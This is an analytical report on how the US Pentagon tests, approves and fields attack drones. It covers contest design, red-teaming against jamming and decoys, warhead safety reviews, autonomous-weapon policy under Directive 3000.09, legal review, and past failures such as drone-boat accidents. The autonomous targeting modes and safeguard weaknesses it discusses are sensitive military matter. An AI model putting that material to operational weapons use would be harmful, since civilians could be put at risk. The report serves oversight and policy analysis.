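In the call, DIU also wanted to know "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone", according to the announcement, which Peck quotes. If a planning model gives a wrong grid reference in one order out of 50, only a trial that compares officers alone, the model alone and both together can show whether the officers catch the error. Judges could use the same comparison for the command software in the Orchestrator prize, and attackers could add a misleading report to see whether anyone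 notices.

Companies had until 24 March to respond, and DIU does not appear to have announced a winner. MYSTIC DEPOT is therefore better evidence of what officials think they lack than of what they can do. The January strategy aims to put new commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release, so a human red team that needs six weeks would finish after the model had reached its users.

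### A short contest and a slow attack

Attackers need time to learn how a system works, fail, and try something else, so the length of a contest matters. Suppose a drone has a serious weakness that a red team working only on that drone would take an average of 30 days (an invented figure) to find, with the same chance of success on each remaining day. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/30).

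| Time available | Days per drone | Chance of finding the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week contest, one team shared among 23 drones | 0.6 | 2% |
| One working week on one drone | 5 | 15% |
| Two weeks on one drone | 14 | 37% |
| From the June qualifier to the late-August final | 70 | 90% |
| The five months allowed for delivery | 150 | 99% |

If a red team finds nothing in a short attack, that should hardly change a buyer's view of a drone's security. A buyer who thinks there is an even chance of a serious weakness should still put it at 46% after five days without a finding, and at 9% after ten weeks. These figures assume that attackers succeed at a steady rate, which real attackers do not, and a good team that has studied similar drones may need only days. The organisers should publish how much time and access the attackers had, because buyers cannot tell how much surviving red-teaming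 means without those details.

The organisers can lengthen the attack without delaying the contest by borrowing a few drones from each leading firm after the qualifier and letting attackers work on them for the ten weeks until the final. The firms will change their software in that time, so the attackers would need a day or two with the final version to see which weaknesses remain. This would take perhaps 20 small teams, or fewer if they specialise in parts that several drones share, such as a radio or flight controller.

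Waiting for the ranking and attacking only the winners' drones would cost less. The first half of each order is not due for two and a half months, so under the same assumptions a team would have about a 92% chance of finding the weakness. But by then the government has already promised to buy the drones, so the order would have to allow it to stop deliveries, or make the firm pay for repairs, if the attackers find something serious.

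### Using the findings and retesting repairs

In Alaska, DIU officials wanted to see whether companies could learn from a failure and improve their systems overnight. This is a good use of a jamming test during development, but it would not be a fair way to rank the companies, because the Army's operators were learning too. By the end of the second day they knew which of their jammers worked best, so a drone flown on the third day faced more effective jamming than one flown on the first.

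For ranked flights, the judges should therefore use the same jamming against every drone, record the settings and vary the order in which the firms fly. Good red teams adapt their attacks to each system, so their findings fit better in a separate pass-or-fail check. If an attack lets an outsider steer the drone or stops the operator from aborting, the drone should stay out of service until the maker has repaired it. A loss of accuracy under heavy jamming can simply lower the drone's score.

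The agreement determines whether a finding affects later production. An Artemis company that meets its contract requirements receives a "success memo", which lets any Pentagon office move quickly to a production contract. If the requirements include no minimum performance under jamming, a company could receive the memo after a trial like the one in Alaska, and the office that later buys the drone may not have observed that trial.

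Firms also need a reason to reveal the weaknesses they know about. DIU's 2022 review recommended letting them do so without legal or contractual penalty. A contest could let firms declare known weaknesses before the red team starts and penalise them only for serious ones they did not declare. The judges should still apply the gate to declared and undeclared weaknesses alike, because a drone that a stranger can steer is unsafe even if its maker disclosed the flaw.

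After a repair, the attackers should repeat the original attack and then try variations on it. If the software chased a decoy, for example, the firm may have taught it to ignore only that decoy. The test team should also rerun some of the ordinary missions, as it would after any retraining.

The organisers can keep every successful attack in a private library and run the relevant ones against each new software version. But if updates arrive every 45 days and attackers need 30 days to find a new weakness, only about two weeks remain before the next update for the firm to repair it and the test team to check the repair. Some updates will have to wait for the red team, or go to troops with a clear note that nobody has yet tested those updates by attacking them.

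## Clearing weapons and autonomous functions for use

A drone that has won a contest and withstood red-team testing may still need five approvals before troops can use it in combat. Different officials grant these approvals using different evidence. A safety board may accept the warhead without considering whether the software picks the right vehicle, and a lawyer may find the weapon lawful even if its battery is a fire hazard.

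| Approval | Who decides | Main evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon safety | Joint weapon safety boards, if two or more services or agencies will use the weapon | Safety data package, sample payloads, tests | Before troops handle live warheads |
| Software safety | The programme's safety engineers, with a service or joint board checking their work | Hazard analysis, review of design and code, safety tests | During development and after changes |
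| Flight clearance | The service's airworthiness authority, and the range's safety staff for flights there | Flight limits, data links, behaviour after a failure | Before military crews fly it |
| Autonomy review | Three senior Pentagon officials | Test results and the means of human control | Before formal development and again before fielding |
| Legal review | Service lawyers, with the Pentagon's General Counsel for weapons in the autonomy review | Intended targets and use, effects, error rates | Before the service acquires or fields it |

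### The joint weapon safety review

The boards work mainly from a safety data package, a detailed safety study of the weapon. The *DoD Safety Data Package Preparation Guide* applies to weapons, ammunition and anything else containing explosives that two or more parts of the Department of Defense intend to use.

In the 2026 contests, the review ran alongside the competition. Firms flew the June qualifier with reusable training payloads, so they did not yet need approval for live warheads. The winners of the munitions prize, who got the review free, were to receive feedback on their designs and safety documents from late April. By 22 June, they had to deliver ten live and ten training payloads of each type and name the drone makers they were working with. The Drone Dominance Program scheduled hands-on checks, penetration tests and arena tests between then and August, alongside the 45-day review.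 In an arena test, testers detonate a warhead inside a ring of panels to record where the fragments go.

Ten live payloads are far too few to prove safety by counting failures. Even if none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 26%. Training payloads had to use the same safe-and-arm device as live ones, so testers could pool all 20 when checking that device, but this lowers the limit only to 14%. The American design standard for fuzes, MIL-STD-1316, allows no more than one failure in a million before the arming sequence begins.

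Reviewers therefore have to reason from the design. They can study the circuit diagrams and the software's flow chart for any single fault that could arm the warhead, and use the physical tests to check their assumptions. A Department of War briefing (2026) lists MIL-STD-1316 and a companion standard for fuze tests, MIL-STD-331, among the standards of a working group that advises the munition safety boards. Reasoning from the design works much less well for a recognition model.

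Reviewers assess each payload together with its drone, so approval for use on one drone does not automatically carry over to another. S2MARTS planned to require every Phase III firm to work with at least two munitions makers, which would mean at least 46 drone-payload combinations for 23 drone models. The programme is promoting a common connector, the Small Universal Payload Interface, which should let reviewers reuse some of their evidence.

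The timetable left little room for mistakes. The programme had planned to publish its list of preferred munitions in late April. *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) reported the list, which included Northrop Grumman and several start-ups, on 9 June. If drone makers first saw the list that day, they had 13 days to agree on partners before the payloads were due.

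Under the prize rules, published on 1 April, payloads at the final were expected to have approval. S2MARTS's contest rules, published later that month, also accepted an approved waiver but did not specify who could grant one, on what evidence or for how long. A waiver is reasonable for a few live shots on a cordoned range, but a first-place order includes at least 3,600 live warheads that soldiers will store, carry and arm. The delivery terms in the contest rules did not require a firm to replace its waiver with full approval before shipping the warheads. General department safety policy may still require this, but the order should state when the waiver ends.

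### What the required safeguards do

Every payload had to have a visible indicator of whether it was safe or armed. This protects whoever picks up the drone, especially after a failed launch, when the operator doesn't know how far the arming sequence got.

The safe-separation timer delays arming after launch, but it measures time rather than distance. At 20 metres a second, a drone flying straight out is 200 metres away after ten seconds, but one that hovers while its operator fixes a bad signal is still overhead. Redundant timers, which the programme listed as desirable, would help with a faulty clock but not with a hovering drone. A sensor that measures distance travelled would help with both.

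The warhead also has to arm on command, which is difficult under jamming. If the operator waits until the target is in sight, the command may not get through, and the drone will arrive with an inert warhead. Arming earlier avoids this, but the drone then flies on with a live warhead and a link that could fail at any moment. A 20 km flight at 20 metres a second takes almost 17 minutes, so the reviewers need to know when in that time operators will arm the warhead.

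The last safeguard, the termination or sterilisation logic, has to work during those 17 minutes too. An operator's command can't reach a jammed drone, so the logic needs an onboard trigger, such as a timer or a boundary set before launch.

All four safeguards reduce the risk of an explosion at the wrong time, but a warhead that passes them all can still hit something it shouldn't, such as an ambulance.

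### Software safety and the Phase III documents

Safety engineers had identified this gap by 2018. In conference slides that year, Fornoff listed lost communications, loss of control over weapons and errors in telling targets apart among the typical hazards of uncrewed military systems. In other slides from 2018, Demmick included AI, fail-safe autonomy and the checking of autonomous functions among areas with "no meaningful safety guidance or policy in place", and warned that rapid acquisition made the difficulties worse.

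The US Department of Defense updated its safety guide for uncrewed systems in August 2021. But Chris DeLuca, the department's director of specialty engineering, said in its *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022) that safety and testing techniques would still need to advance.

Engineers have an established method for deciding how much safety work a piece of software needs, which is described in slides from NAVAIR (2021), the Navy's air systems command. They first put the software in a control category based on how much it does by itself. They then combine this category with the severity of the worst failure to get a criticality index, which sets how deeply they must analyse and test the software.

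Suppose a recognition model could cause a fatal strike on the wrong people. If it only suggests targets to an operator who has time to reject them, it could fall into the fourth of the five categories in MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard. Engineers would then analyse its requirements and architecture and run in-depth safety tests. If the same model attacks by itself once the link to the operator fails, it belongs in the first category, and engineers must also analyse the detailed design and the code.

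The extra analysis helps with conventional software, such as the logic that decides when the link has failed. It helps less with a learned model, because the code that runs the model can stay the same whatever data the firm trained it on. The errors are in the numbers the model learned, and engineers find them mainly by testing. NAVAIR therefore advised that expectations of an AI system should include a likelihood of success.

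The two Phase III documents, on software safety and on safety data, may cover more than Phase II did, since their titles refer to the whole armed aircraft and not only its payload. NSTXL's public page doesn't summarise what firms must show about autonomy or target recognition, and the titles alone don't establish that the documents cover either.

A conventional software safety programme would require formal analysis of the abort command and the lost-link logic. For target recognition, it would also need error rates from tests, such as how often the model proposes a civilian vehicle as a target, at what range, in what light and with which software version.

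### Flight clearance

Each US service clears its own aircraft to fly. An application for clearance typically covers the aircraft's flight limits, the wind and weather it can handle, its navigation sources, and the delays and backups in its data links.

AFWERX does not appear to have a separate clearance process, so its projects use the ordinary Air Force one. Civil aviation rules normally apply while a small firm's own pilots fly its prototype. The Air Force has to clear the aircraft before Air Force crews can fly it. A new sensor on an existing helicopter also needs approval, as a modification.

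According to the Department of War, Edwards Air Force Base in California has a dry lakebed where firms can fly small drones, and a test wing that oversees safety and can sign cooperative research agreements with companies. The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) lets commanders at the rank of colonel test non-lethal autonomous small drones in controlled settings, in coordination with the installation commander. This permission does not cover lethal drones or issuing drones to troops.

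For a range's safety staff, what a drone does after losing contact may be the most important fact about it. A drone flying at 20 metres a second will travel at most another 100 metres if it lands within five seconds. If it keeps flying with 20 km of range left, it could come down anywhere within that distance, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Safety staff prefer to remove a hazard through design before relying on warnings and procedures, so they will probably ask a firm for an independent cut-off, or a boundary that the drone's main software can't override.

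### Directive 3000.09: which weapons need senior review

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It determines which weapons need an extra review, as Lawfare explains, but does not ban any type. A former official whose office produced the 2023 rewrite wrote in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had thought the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons.

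An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Gubrud (2015), otherwise a critic of the directive, found this definition helpful because it avoids arguments about whether machines have free will. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

An autonomous weapon needs approval twice. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the place of the research official. The directive exempts four groups:

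- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only objects, not people
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, under the same two conditions
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means against objects, such as jamming

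The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, which probably include the simplest attack drones. A drone that searches a building for people and attacks them by itself does not fit any exemption.

Exempt weapons still need ordinary approvals. Whatever the acquisition pathway, officials should also document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. The programme manager for a drone with pixel locking should therefore be able to produce that document.

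Gubrud objected that the semi-autonomous exemption permitted weapons intended to kill people. The objection overlooks the ordinary approvals these weapons still need, but no senior official has to consider whether a drone's lock reliably stays on the right vehicle. Gubrud also criticised a waiver of the senior review for urgent military need, and the 2023 version has a similar waiver.

In a contest, a firm may develop a drone with its own money before any Pentagon official sees it. The directive's approval "before formal development" then comes too late to influence the design, so the approval before fielding matters more. Drone Dominance orders are legally prototypes, but the Phase II rules describe sending trainers to bases during "unit fielding", so officials would find it hard to argue that fielding had not begun.

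The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational tests, for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of pathway. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against adaptive enemies, stays within the limits its operator intended and is robust enough to minimise failures. The directive sets no number for sufficient confidence, so a tester who wants 3,000 clean runs and a manager who wants 80 could both cite it.

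Services must also test changes made after the initial operational test. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If its software is updated every 45 days, someone must decide about eight times a year whether a new review is needed.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update of the directive (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) gives a 90-day deadline, which passed in September. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is the one to follow.

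Outsiders can't easily check whether officials apply the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through it, and that a defence official declined in January 2023 to discuss individual systems.

### A drone that continues after its link is cut

Whether a drone that continues without a link needs senior review depends mainly on who selects the target.

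If the operator locks the drone onto a tank and the link fails 300 metres away, the drone finishes the attack about 15 seconds later. It is semi-autonomous and exempt because the operator selected the target. A drone that loses contact on the way out, flies to the search area and waits there for the link to return is also exempt, because it does not select a target. If it instead searches the area and attacks whatever it recognises as a tank, it is an autonomous weapon and needs both senior approvals.

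Some cases are harder to classify. If the operator marks a convoy before the link fails and the drone then picks one of the trucks, the convoy may count as a specific group that the operator selected, though "any vehicle on this road" probably would not. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* argues that the Pentagon's definitions are too imprecise, because many existing weapons fit more than one of them, depending on the mode in use.

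An exempt drone still has to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its operator intended. If it can't, the directive requires it to stop or get further instructions, and a drone without a link can only stop. If the drone loses its lock on the tank during those last 15 seconds, it should break off the attack rather than choose the car next to the tank. Testers could check this by cutting the link, hiding the target behind smoke and recording what the drone does next.

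The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the review process into law and add requirements for the weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would need a way to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe means of taking manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. A one-way drone would have difficulty meeting all of these requirements under jamming, because its operator can't communicate with it and the explosion destroys any records it hasn't transmitted.

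### Legal review

In a legal review, lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause needless suffering and whether troops can direct it at military targets rather than civilians. They can assess an unguided warhead largely from its blast and fragments. If a weapon uses target recognition, the answer to the last question depends on error rates, so the lawyers need data that a contest may not have collected. The review covers only the uses they considered, so a drone cleared for use against armour in open desert may need another review before troops use it in a town.

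Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that under a memo of 5 November, completed legal reviews of counter-drone weapons go to the General Counsel's office through the legal adviser of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The memo drops an earlier line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel. This change may be only clerical, since, according to a footnote, the memo was revised to remove references to that post.

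Officials must also record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo doesn't cover attack drones, but a similar rule for them would put pressure on reviewers to finish quickly.

### A checklist for one drone

Suppose a firm enters a long-range drone with a 2 kg warhead. It can finish an attack on a vehicle that the operator has locked. It also has a "hunt" mode, in which it searches a marked square after losing its link and attacks the first armoured vehicle it recognises. The programme manager should work through these steps:

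1. **Settle its autonomy status.** The hunt mode brings the whole drone under senior review, even if operators seldom use it. The firm can seek approval or remove the mode. Hiding it in a menu is probably not enough, because the exemption requires that there be no such mode. If the firm removes it, officials should record why the drone is exempt.
2. **Clear it to fly without explosives.** The range needs to know how far the drone can travel after losing contact and what independent device can stop it. A colonel may be able to authorise tests of the hunt mode with an inert payload.
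3. **Analyse the software.** The lost-link and abort logic need the deepest analysis. The recognition model needs measured error rates, including for civilian vehicles that resemble armour.
4. **Submit the drone and warhead together.** The schedule should allow 45 days for the review, plus time to correct a fault and resubmit. The package should state when operators will arm the warhead under jamming. If the firm receives a waiver, the manager should get its conditions and end date in writing.
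5. **Give the lawyers the test results.** They need the intended targets, the places of use and the error rates, and should state any limits on use in terms an operator can follow.
6. **Check the version before delivery.** If the firm has retrained the recognition model since any of these reviews, the manager should ask each reviewer whether the approval still holds, and keep the new version off the drones until they have answered.

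## Deciding whether a winner is ready to field

Once a drone has won its contest and gained its approvals, officials can buy more prototypes, place a production order, issue the drone to a few units, or send it back to its maker. Production and issue are separate decisions, because a factory can start work while soldiers are still trying out the first fifty drones. The Drone Dominance programme made both decisions at once. Travis Metz, who runs it, told senators in March 2026 that orders would follow within days of the first contest and that the drones would go to about 17 military units over five months (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026).

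| Decision | When it makes sense | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Buy more prototypes | The idea works, but the design or its military use is unsettled | A list of open questions and a test for each |
| Place a production order | The design is stable and a service wants it | Repeated success in the intended conditions; factory output that matches the tested drones; money for training and repairs |
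| Issue to selected units | Daily use would answer questions that a test range cannot | Safety approvals, written limits on use, and a way to record faults and stop flights |
| Send back for work | A fault is dangerous or makes the product useless | A description that lets the maker reproduce the fault, then a retest |

GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes DIU projects that have taken several of these paths. After two firms finished design work on a more efficient type of aircraft, the Air Force paid for further prototyping of one design. Harmonious Rook, an AI project that uses commercial data to detect interference with satellite navigation, was already supporting operations in several organisations when its prototype agreements ended. Two small underwater vehicles completed their prototype projects in 2019, but the Navy did not give either a production contract until 2023,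 when the evidence from the prototypes was four years old.

### What the contest leaves unknown

Senator Mazie Hirono asked Metz where the military would keep 300,000 drones and whether they would become obsolete. He replied that troops would use most of them in training and that few would stay in storage for longer than a matter of months. But a force also buys weapons for use in a war, and a battery that worked in August may not hold its charge after two winters in a shipping container. A service can check for this by storing part of each batch as a unit would and flying a few dozen of those drones every six months.

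Maintenance matters less for a drone that flies once than for a fighter aircraft, but the ground stations, spare batteries and training payloads have to last. Metz left long-term plans for maintaining this equipment to the services. Before placing a large order, a service should know who repairs a broken ground station, how long that takes, and whether a unit can manage without the company's staff.

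Metz called the operators' two hours of training in the first Gauntlet a proxy for whether ordinary troops could use the drones, but he also said the operators were experienced. A soldier who has never flown a drone will need more training, and a unit has to train replacements when its best pilots leave.

A contest judges each firm's drone by itself, but a unit has to use it alongside its other systems. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who had become director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group by March 2026, visited a special forces unit in Alabama that was operating six to eight systems, each requiring different skills. He wanted to standardise on one or two, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). Splitting orders among ten winners protects the Pentagon if one supplier fails, but it adds to this problem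 unless each unit receives only one or two models.

### DIU's transition record

DIU made 450 prototype awards in the 2016 to 2023 fiscal years, and 62 of them (about 14%) led to production. DIU told GAO that its transition rate was 51%, because it counts only projects with at least one completed prototype. Beck later reported another 13 transitions for the 2024 fiscal year and a cumulative rate of 56%. Those 13 bring the total to 75 out of 531 awards, still 14%.

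The lower figure, 14%, is somewhat unfair to DIU because many prototypes were unfinished and DIU sometimes pays several firms to attempt the same job. The higher figure excludes projects that never completed a prototype. The lower figure is more comparable to iDEX's 15%, which also includes unfinished projects.

DIU counts a transition when a completed prototype results in a production or service contract with any part of the US government. A contract for ten drones therefore counts as much as one for ten thousand, and nobody needs to have used the product yet. DIU officials told GAO that a prototype that works can also fail to transition, because the office that wants it may struggle to find long-term funding. They considered a transition rate of about 50% to reflect a reasonable level of risk.

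GAO's main criticism was that DIU could not tell whether it was succeeding. Only two of the five performance goals in DIU's earlier strategy had targets and deadlines, and both concerned speed. DIU missed one of them badly, since 85% of awards took longer than the 90-day target and the average was about 172 days. In 2023 DIU adopted a new strategy focused on the military's most critical needs, but by September 2024 it had not set measurable goals for it. DIU accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, and in May 2025 it said that it planned to include targets in its 2026 annual assessment. GAO still listed all six as open in the status list published with that update.

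DIU officials gave the number of products that reach fielding plans as an example of a likely future measure. A better measure would be how many products still work, and how many units still want them, a year after delivery.

A prototype project can also be completed successfully well before the system is fielded. In August 2026 the shipbuilder HII announced that DIU had recognised the completion of its Watcher drone-boat prototype for the Marine Corps, according to Intelligence Community News' *Watcher sUSV passes DoW test*. HII had tested two boats at sea the previous December. The recognition makes a production contract possible, but the Marines would still need to find out how the boats hold up over months of use.

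### Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field several thousand air and sea drones within 18 to 24 months, mainly to counter China's military build-up. The drones were to be cheap enough to lose in battle. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) led the work. Shortly before the deadline, its director, Doug Beck, told Congress that the thousands of drones would arrive that summer.

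The first part of Replicator did not fully meet its goal of putting drones in the hands of troops by August 2025. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) reported that T. S. Allen, who had directed that part until early that summer, said his team had supplied hundreds of drones and had thousands more on contract. Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, reported that Allen thought the goal had been on track when he left. The contracts were progress, but drones on contract had not yet reached troops.

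The exact number is classified. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's more important achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys such systems. They may be right, but outsiders have little to check the claim against. Even some members of Congress had trouble getting information, which the Congressional Research Service warned could raise doubts about whether the department had properly analysed the drones' capabilities and costs.

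The programme had problems besides slow factories. DroneXL (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that several of the chosen systems had repeatedly failed in tests and that the Pentagon had made mistakes in buying them. The Pentagon also needed software to make different companies' drones work together, and DIU did not award the contracts for it until 2024. Testing the drones and software separately could not show whether they worked together.

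The Pentagon later said the entire Replicator portfolio had moved from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. At the March hearing, Senator Roger Wicker said the group would lead on larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the group's budget for fiscal 2026 was $225.9 million and that the administration requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request covered training and sustainment as well as purchases, so it would pay for much of what a contest leaves out. But by September, all except $1 billion of the request depended on a separate budget bill that seemed unlikely to pass. Marks says all the group's systems are classified, so the public can't tell whether the drones that failed under Replicator now work.

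### Drone boats off California

On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel sped past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the vessel had received an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. The Navy cut the test short, held a safety stand-down and began adding safety procedures.

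A few weeks later, in a separate Navy test off the California coast, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a republished Reuters investigation, names the makers as Saronic and BlackSea, and says that BlackSea also made the vessel in the June accident. One person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a mix of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment.

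DIU, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris after the collision. L3Harris's software controlled some of the vessels. DIU declined to comment to Reuters, and L3Harris said that it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. L3Harris (2024) had announced a DIU prototype that it said would control hundreds or even thousands of vehicles at once and that users could trust in contested environments. The pause doesn't prove that the company's software caused either accident, and neither DIU nor the Navy has published a finding. No public evidence connects the accidents with the way DIU chose its suppliers.

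Another failure, in May 2025, involved autonomy software from Anduril, a large defence start-up. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the Navy was launching about 30 drone boats when the boats rejected their inputs and went idle. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but its own staff wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military.

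Idling is often sensible when a machine can't interpret its instructions, but an idle boat in busy water is an obstacle, as the July collision showed. Testers who order a vehicle to abort should therefore keep recording after it stops and check whether nearby vehicles can avoid it.

The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies Saronic's boat in the collision as a Corsair. In June 2026 a Corsair picked up the two crew members of an Army helicopter that had gone down off Oman, apparently the first US military rescue of its kind, according to Ars Technica's *Drone boat picked up downed US Army helicopter pilots* (2026). One rescue is good evidence that the boat can do valuable work in a real operation, but weak evidence of how often Corsairs stall.

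### Crashes in later trials

Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes two failures of Anduril's Altius, a winged drone, in Air Force tests in Florida in November 2025. One dropped from an aircraft and dived 8,000 feet into the ground, and the other spiralled down soon afterwards. Anduril called the incidents isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million.

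Nobody can work out a failure rate from these figures, because Reuters knew of the crashes but not how many test flights had failed, and Anduril gave a number of hours without the results. The contract for the new drones covers testing and training, so buying them may have been a reasonable way to get more test articles. Reuters does not trace the faults to a contest.

In January 2025 a Ghost X, Anduril's small reconnaissance helicopter, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. The Army said the drone had performed strongly in several climates but needed better power management in extreme cold.

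### Soldiers in the Mojave

In July 2026 the Army took more than 8,500 soldiers to Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, for ten days of mock battles against a trained opposing force. The soldiers' drones included the Archer from Neros, which has won orders in both Drone Dominance contests. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* collected the soldiers' opinions but does not establish whether these Archers were the version that Neros entered.

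| Drone | What soldiers reported | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neros Archer | Ridges and competing radio signals broke the link; the case and 11 batteries exhausted a team on its first climb | None |
| Anduril Bolt-M | Overheated when it hovered; needed better cameras | Faster work on cooling, software and procedures; better sensors would add weight or cost |
| Teledyne FLIR Rogue 1 | Up to ten minutes to assemble; a 30-second lag | Doubted the lag; said soldiers had too little training |

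The drones also did well. One platoon that had lost most of its vehicles on the first day used a drone to find and destroy enemy vehicles without exposing its soldiers. The Archer team reported no crashes after it began using an antenna on a tripod, but restoring a lost link sometimes meant carrying the antenna uphill, which could reveal the team's position.

Soldiers worked around most of the faults. The Archer team cut its load to two batteries, Bolt-M pilots kept the drone moving, and others laid T-shirts soaked in ice over hot equipment. Workarounds can hide a fault from a buyer, because the mission succeeds and nobody records that the drone could not hover over a target. Officials deciding whether to field a system should list its workarounds as limits on use.

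Soldiers flew the drones well short of their advertised ranges, partly because they had to share the airspace with other aircraft, so the exercise doesn't show that the makers exaggerated. It also remained unclear whether the drones were connected to the Army's new command network. Anduril said its Bolt-M was, but none of the soldiers interviewed said that the drones they tested were.

The Army had kept company staff out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without their help. This made the trial more realistic but made it harder to tell a malfunction from a pilot's mistake. The Army Test and Evaluation Command solves this problem for the command network by matching each soldier's complaint with the system's digital logs. The same method could settle whether the Rogue 1 drone really lagged by 30 seconds. Because the reconnaissance squadron disbanded soon after the exercise, much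 of what its soldiers learned now depends on Army observers' notes.

### When early fielding works as a test

Supporters of early fielding argue that soldiers will find faults that range tests would not reveal, and the Mojave exercise supports this. A February contest in Georgia cannot show how a drone performs in desert heat or whether tired soldiers will carry 11 batteries up a ridge. Early fielding can also be fast. Beck describes a small Army drone project that went from idea to first fielding in six months with $15 million from DIU, whereas the Pentagon's rapid acquisition pathway takes two to five years on average.

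Manufacturers can also respond quickly. Early versions of Anduril's Ghost struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine, and in December 2023 the company delivered a revised model that it says dealt with the problem. Because this account and the report that the Ghost X's rotor was fixed both come from the company, there is good reason to have soldiers repeat the flights that failed.

This kind of learning works for overheating, because the drone usually gives some warning, the pilot can bring it home, and the crew can describe what happened. An engine that starts by itself gives no warning, and the captain of the support boat learned of that fault only when thrown into the harbour. The first sign of a target recognition fault may be a death. Testers should look for such faults using inert payloads on cleared ranges before troops rely on the system.

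Even then, some rare faults will reach troops, and the harm depends partly on how quickly units are warned. If units fly 100 sorties a day and a dangerous fault causes an accident once in 500 flights, each day of delay after the first accident adds 0.2 accidents on average. If the warning takes ten days to reach every unit, that means about two more accidents. A same-day warning prevents nearly all of them, even before anyone repairs the drone.

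### A staged release

A service can get most of the benefits of early use by gradually increasing the number of users and the danger of the payload. The flight numbers below are illustrative and apply to a drone that has already passed its contest and safety reviews.

| Stage | Who flies | Payload | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One unit, with company engineers present | Training | 300 recorded flights without a dangerous fault |
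| 2 | Three units in different climates, without company help | Training | 1,500 more flights, including jamming, night and use alongside other systems |
| 3 | The same units | Live, for a few permitted uses | No unexplained incident; limits on use written into the manual |
| 4 | All units | Live | Continued reporting and checks on stored drones |

A fault that occurs once in 500 flights has a 45% chance of appearing in the first stage and a 95% chance in the second, provided the flights use the function that fails. The reusable training payloads in each Drone Dominance order make this many flights affordable. Having engineers present at first helps distinguish malfunctions from pilot error, and withdrawing them later shows whether a unit can manage without them.

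The service should write down its stop conditions before the first flight, when nobody is yet under pressure to meet a delivery date. If a drone moves or arms without a command, ignores an abort, or locks on to friendly troops or civilians, every unit flying drones with the same software should ground them. For ordinary crashes, the service should set a threshold. If it can accept a 5% crash rate, it could pause flights at the tenth crash in 100 flights. A drone that crashes on 5% of flights would trigger that pause only about 3% of the time, while one that crashes on 15% would trigger it about 94% of the time. A safety officer should be able to order either kind of stop without asking the programme manager.

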